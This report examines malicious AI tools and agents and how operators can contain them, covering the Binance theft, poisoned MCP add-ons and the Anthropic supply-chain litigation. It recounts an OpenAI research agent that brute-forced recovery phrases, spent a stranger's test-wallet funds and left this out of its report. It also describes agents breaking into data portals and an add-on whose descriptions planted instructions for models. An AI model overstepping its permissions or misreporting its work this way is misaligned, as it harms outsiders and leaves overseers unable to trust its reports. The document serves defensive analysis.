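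The findings are also preliminary. They come from the company that lost the money, and independent reviewers have not yet examined them. The FBI attributes the theft to a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, and North Korea denies it. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, but frozen assets have not yet been returned to their owner. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance has rebuilt systems and withdrawn credentials connected to the affected engineers.

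### The model that spent someone else's test money

On 26 June 2026, an internal research model at OpenAI was updating a cryptocurrency trading app. To test its work, it had to pay fees on Sepolia, a practice version of the Ethereum network whose tokens have little or no real value. Developers normally get these tokens free, but according to OpenAI's incident report, the model failed to get any and used a wallet without permission instead (cited in Grigera Naón, 2026, *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*).

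An OpenAI model tried to find a crypto wallet with funds by guessing common recovery phrases, which are lists of words that give access to a wallet, according to Schenck (2026), in *AI has graduated from hacking companies to stealing from crypto wallets*. Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* reports that the model searched 362 addresses. It then used the private key of a wallet with funds to put an app's programs on a test network. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks*, reports that the model left the spending out of its report on the work.

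A person who read only that report would have had no reason to ask where the money came from. OpenAI had more information. Schenck writes that the model weighed the ethics of using the wallet before going ahead, which OpenAI could hardly know without a record of the model's reasoning. Anyone can read Sepolia's transactions, including this payment, but an observer would have needed a reason to look at that wallet. News of the incident appeared on 16 October, 16 weeks after it happened, when journalists reported on OpenAI's disclosure.

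Journalists disagree about what to call the incident. Grigera Naón's headline uses "robbed", while Dent's, *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* (2026), puts "stole" in quotation marks. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI classified the act as unauthorised use and that the tokens had no market value.

"Malicious" is harder to justify, because the word usually implies a wish to do harm, and the OpenAI model seems to have been trying only to finish its assigned task. It harmed a third party while working for its operator, whereas an attacker who steals bank details through an expense assistant is working against the company.

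The wallet incident still counts as hidden malicious behaviour if the model went against its instructions, because its report did not reveal the spending. Whether it went against them depends on whether instructions include unstated limits. OpenAI had not authorised the model to collect or spend the tokens, but the published accounts do not mention an order to leave other people's wallets alone. An employer would not expect to have to give an employee that order. If the same standard applies to an AI tool, the incident counts as hidden malicious behaviour, although the harm was tiny.

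The model had considered whether using the wallet was right, so this was not an error like the one in which a coding assistant failed to find a file and leaked passwords. Kovacs also describes OpenAI models that were asked to look up public data but instead broke into the live systems, forged access tokens and took records that were not public. These models too were apparently trying to complete a task, but the possible harm to outsiders was much greater, and a data owner whose private records have leaked has little reason to care that nobody ordered it.

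The model may have left the spending out of its report to hide it, expecting someone to object, or it may have been summarising the app's progress and treated the source of the fees as a detail. It had weighed the ethics, which makes the first explanation more plausible but does not prove it. In either case, an operator who supervises a model mainly by reading its reports could mistake less complete reports for better behaviour, since both lead to fewer reported problems.

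### Cases that nobody reports

Security companies that sell protection against such attacks found both malicious add-ons. Koi ends its report with an advertisement for its own product, and Snyk recommends its own scanner. Selling protection gives these companies a reason to make an attack sound large, as with the 300 organisations that may have used postmark-mcp, but also a reason to search for attacks that nobody else is looking for. Without them, both add-ons might have gone unnoticed for longer.

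The technical findings about postmark-mcp are easier to trust than the estimates of the damage. Snyk published the package's code, so other programmers can read the line that copied the mail. The OSV entry, which credits Google's open-source security team, also identifies version 1.0.16 as the first malicious one. Outsiders cannot check how many companies had mail copied in the same way. The developer has not explained what happened to the messages, and a company that found the hidden recipient in its logs might prefer not to announce it.

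AI developers also have an interest in how their own incidents look. OpenAI published the wallet case itself, but its disclosures have not always been complete. According to *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026), outside researchers found undisclosed attacks by the company's agents on Australian government sites, a US data site and the University of New Mexico. Whether or not OpenAI knew about these attacks, a count based on its own disclosures would have been too low.

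The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. The two add-ons had publicly readable code, the Binance thieves took billions of dollars, and OpenAI could examine its own model's records. An add-on that ran on a private server and copied a few documents a month would leave much less evidence. These four incidents therefore can't show how common malicious tools are. The scans of public add-ons are a better, though incomplete, source for that.

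The speed of discovery in these cases is also misleading, because malicious add-ons that nobody discovers produce no case reports. Pillar reported Deadbugz within about a day, and postmark-mcp lasted about eight days after it turned malicious. If half of all malicious add-ons were discovered within two weeks and the other half never were, every case report would still describe a discovery within two weeks.

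## Protections that do not depend on noticing the malice

An operator who can't tell whether a tool is malicious can still limit the harm it could do. Most of the methods come from ordinary computer security. They restrict the system around the model, so they can contain even a backdoor that no test would find. They do little when the harm is in the tool's normal output, as with a coding assistant that plants security holes.

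The operator first has to know which tools it is running. In ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*, Idan Dardikman of Koi complains that MCP servers "don't appear in any asset inventory". Koi sells software for finding them, but it is true that a company can't restrict a tool it doesn't know about.

### Fixed versions and signatures

Many programs install updates automatically. An operator can instead lock the program to an exact version by recording the checksum of a copy it has examined and rejecting any file that doesn't match. An update then takes effect only after someone approves it.

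Locking postmark-mcp to the installed version would have protected only the earliest users. The harmless versions were the newest for about two days, so anyone who installed the add-on later would probably have locked in a malicious version.

Pinning a version doesn't help if the program runs on someone else's computer. The Deadbugz server changed its function descriptions without any update on the user's side. The software that runs an agent could store a checksum of the descriptions when the user approves them, and refuse any that differ. That would have kept the Deadbugz instructions from reaching the model, but it wouldn't detect a server that copied the data it received and didn't change its descriptions.

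The main drawback of staying on one version is that the operator also misses security fixes. Attackers learn about the flaws in old software, so the operator has to review updates promptly or run a program with known weaknesses.

The digital signatures that hid Snoogle's backdoor can also protect a download. A maker signs each release with its secret key, and the operator's computer rejects a file if the signature doesn't match. A valid signature proves who published the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the publisher is honest. A signature check would have exposed the counterfeit programming tools in the XcodeGhost case, because the attackers couldn't sign them as Apple.

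A rule that accepted only Postmark's signature would have blocked the postmark-mcp add-on, but a rule that accepted any valid signature would have let it through if the developer had signed it with their own key. Checking signatures takes almost no effort, but somebody has to decide which publishers to accept, and a short list excludes good tools from small developers.

### Permissions and connections

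An operator can also give a tool only the access its job requires. The expense assistant needs receipts, bank details and a way to pay claims, but it does not need access to the staff's email. An agent that followed the Deadbugz instructions in a container without login keys or cloud credentials would have found none to steal. Minimal permissions would not have stopped postmark-mcp, which needed permission to send email and used it to send extra copies.

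*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces. A skill's author can list the tools it uses in a permissions field, but in at least one major agent this only removes the confirmation prompts for those tools. The skill can still use all the others. Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header listed any tools, and 59% of those listed less than the skill could do. By contrast, Android blocks whatever a phone app hasn't requested, so developers tend to request too much.

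The operator therefore has to set the limits itself, and these may often interfere little with the tools' work. Pandey and colleagues found signs that half of the skills could run commands, 31% could send data over the network and 13% could use credentials. If those figures are right, an operator could cut off network access for the other 69% without breaking them. But a language model inferred these abilities from the skills' files, and the sample left out the most and least popular skills, so the percentages are rough. Someone also has to work out what each tool needs and revise the limits when its job changes, which tempts busy operators to grant every permission.

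A firewall outside the tool can similarly restrict it to a list of permitted addresses. For the expense assistant, these might be the payment system and the company's travel database, so an attempt to send account numbers to a stranger's server would fail whether or not anyone suspected the assistant. The firewall would also have stopped the presentation skill from uploading its user's files.

A list of permitted connections would not have stopped postmark-mcp, because the add-on needed to contact only Postmark, which then delivered the copies like any other mail. Blocking the copies would have required a list of permitted recipients, which is impractical for a business that writes to new customers every day. A list of connections is also a poor fit for an agent that searches the web, because a list long enough for the agent to do its job probably includes a site where a thief can open an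 account.

For the most serious actions, *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools* recommends a confirmation step that the agent can't bypass. It compares this to the rule in many companies that two people must approve a wire transfer. Such a step might have slowed the Binance thieves, who would have had to deceive or impersonate a second person. The step should be used rarely, though, because the testers who approved dozens of routine requests let most of the dangerous ones through.

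### Decoys and separate records

A company can leave a fake access key where only a thief would look. If someone tries to use the key, that points to theft, even if nobody has noticed anything odd in the tool's work. The decoy doesn't prevent the theft, but it can reveal it early.

This measure has the best evidence, from the Dragos experiment and the large scan of public skills. A decoy among the credentials on a user's machine could also have exposed Deadbugz, if the thief had tried to use it. With postmark-mcp, the company would have had to email a fake key through the add-on and hope the developer used it.

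Decoys are easy to set up, but someone has to keep track of them and respond to the alarms. An agent might also find a decoy by accident and use it to finish a task, much as OpenAI's model used a stranger's wallet. That would be a different problem from theft, but the operator would still want to know about it.

Records are most useful when the tool can't change them. In the HAT-Lab experiment, a hijacked agent deleted the evidence of its theft from the mailbox. It could not have deleted a copy of the log kept on a system where it had no write access.

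Such records don't help if nobody reads them, and few people have time to read every line. A program can do the routine checking by comparing the tool's own report with the outside record. The confirmation from postmark-mcp listed one recipient, while Postmark's log should have shown two. In the wallet case, a list of the payments made during the job would have included the one missing from the model's report. The operator has to pay for storage, write a comparison for each tool, and protect the log, which is another store of private data.

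### The measures against the incidents

The table gives the likely effect of each measure on the four incidents and on the break-ins at the hosting companies. Only the bold entry comes from a test, and the rest are inferred from published accounts.

| Measure | postmark-mcp | Deadbugz | Binance theft | OpenAI wallet | Break-ins at AI hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | Prevents it for the earliest users | Prevents it if descriptions are fixed too | No effect | No effect | No effect |
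| Signed releases | Prevents it if only Postmark's signature counts | No effect | Unclear | No effect | No effect |
| Minimal permissions | No effect | Prevents the theft of keys | Unclear | Unclear | Limits the loss if prompts contain fewer secrets |
| Permitted connections | No effect | Prevents it unless the server is on the list | Unclear | No effect, as the job needed the network | No effect |
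| Fake credentials | Unlikely to reveal it | Reveals it if the thief tries them | Unclear | No effect | **Revealed three break-ins** |
| Separate records | Reveals it | Reveals it | Unclear | Reveals it | No effect for customers |

The Binance column is mostly unclear because little is public about the AI tool's part in the theft. A signature check might have caught the tampered developer tool in June, but Binance detected that infection anyway.

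No measure works in every column, so an operator needs several. Researchers could test each measure properly by repeating the attacks against companies with and without it. Removing a backdoor without finding it would also protect operators, but the methods proven to do this require a mathematical structure that an agent's work doesn't have.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness, so the requirement would cover the bank's loan classifier but probably not the expense assistant.

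Article 14 requires makers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the system's decisions and to stop it. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two qualified people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

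None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 14 protects better against errors than against malice. An overseer can reverse a bad decision only after recognising that it is bad, and has no reason to press the stop button while the system seems to be working. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak defence, given how little warnings helped people notice hijacked agents. A second checker may catch a false face match, but will also miss a theft if the payment they both check is correct.

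An overseer can verify facts about the tool's surroundings much more reliably than they can notice malice. With the right records, an ordinary IT employee can confirm which version is running, what it has permission to do and which addresses it contacted. Article 12 of the EU AI Act helps by requiring high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, but it does not require the operator to keep those records where the system can't alter them.

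### Outside auditors in the United States

The United States has no equivalent law, but several AI companies made voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November 2026). Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before the standards exist.

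An auditor can check much that a customer can't. A company's records should show who can change the training data or the weights, whether someone reviews those changes, and whether the released model is the one the company tested. An auditor can also compare the company's public disclosures with its internal incident records. This would be useful because outside researchers have found attacks by OpenAI's agents that the company had not disclosed.

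Certifying that a model has no hidden behaviour is harder. Even with the best tool in *AuditBench*, the auditing agent often failed. An auditor with the training data would have a better chance, as the human auditing game suggests, but a clean result would still leave room for doubt. A company could make the result more informative by also giving the auditor models with planted backdoors, without saying which they were. If the auditor found nine of ten planted backdoors, a clean result on the real model would mean more than if they found two. However, this would only test how well the auditor finds the kinds of backdoor that somebody thought to plant.

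### When the operator distrusts the maker

In 2026 the question of whether to trust a supplier reached court in a dispute between the US government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth used two laws to designate the company a supply-chain risk, excluding it from supplying the department's sensitive systems. The memorandum behind the decision described Claude as "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors.

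The department first argued that Anthropic might alter or switch off Claude during a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records unrebutted evidence that Anthropic can't change a model, shut it down or see the prompts once the model is on the department's systems. To update it, Anthropic has to supply a new model, which cloud providers and the department test before use. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update.

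The research on backdoors supports part of this worry. The department's testers give each new model realistic prompts and compare its answers with a baseline, but those prompts could easily omit a well-chosen trigger. This is true of every supplier's models. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so the only difference was the government's distrust of Anthropic.

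Anthropic's open refusal is weak evidence that it would secretly sabotage a model. A saboteur would want the department to keep using the model, so it would have good reason to sign whatever contract the department offered. A public quarrel could give a company a new motive for sabotage, but the department had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a security clearance and had recorded no supply-chain concern before March.

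On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The law at issue concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she read it as aimed at "covert acts or hacks", not at open disagreement over a contract. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism.

A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, and the majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) decided that this requires no bad motive. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked.

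The majority's reasoning treats a developer's continuing influence over its model as a risk in itself. Anthropic said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the department can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". Staying on one version would keep out a malicious update, but the department would fall behind as newer models improved. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* similarly argues, in the government's favour, that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

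Announced restrictions are not hidden behaviour, though, and a customer who dislikes them can choose another product. Anthropic's lawyer made this point in court, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Undisclosed restrictions would be closer to a backdoor, and Lawfare reports that the government also worried about those. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson thought the law covered only deliberate subversion by deceptive means. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the majority's reading could apply to any contractor that enforces limits the department dislikes.

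The two rulings apply laws with different wording, so they conflict less over the definition of a supply-chain risk than their outcomes suggest. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the courts disagree about the government's motive. The appeals court found that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

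On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force, but the one Lin ruled on does not.
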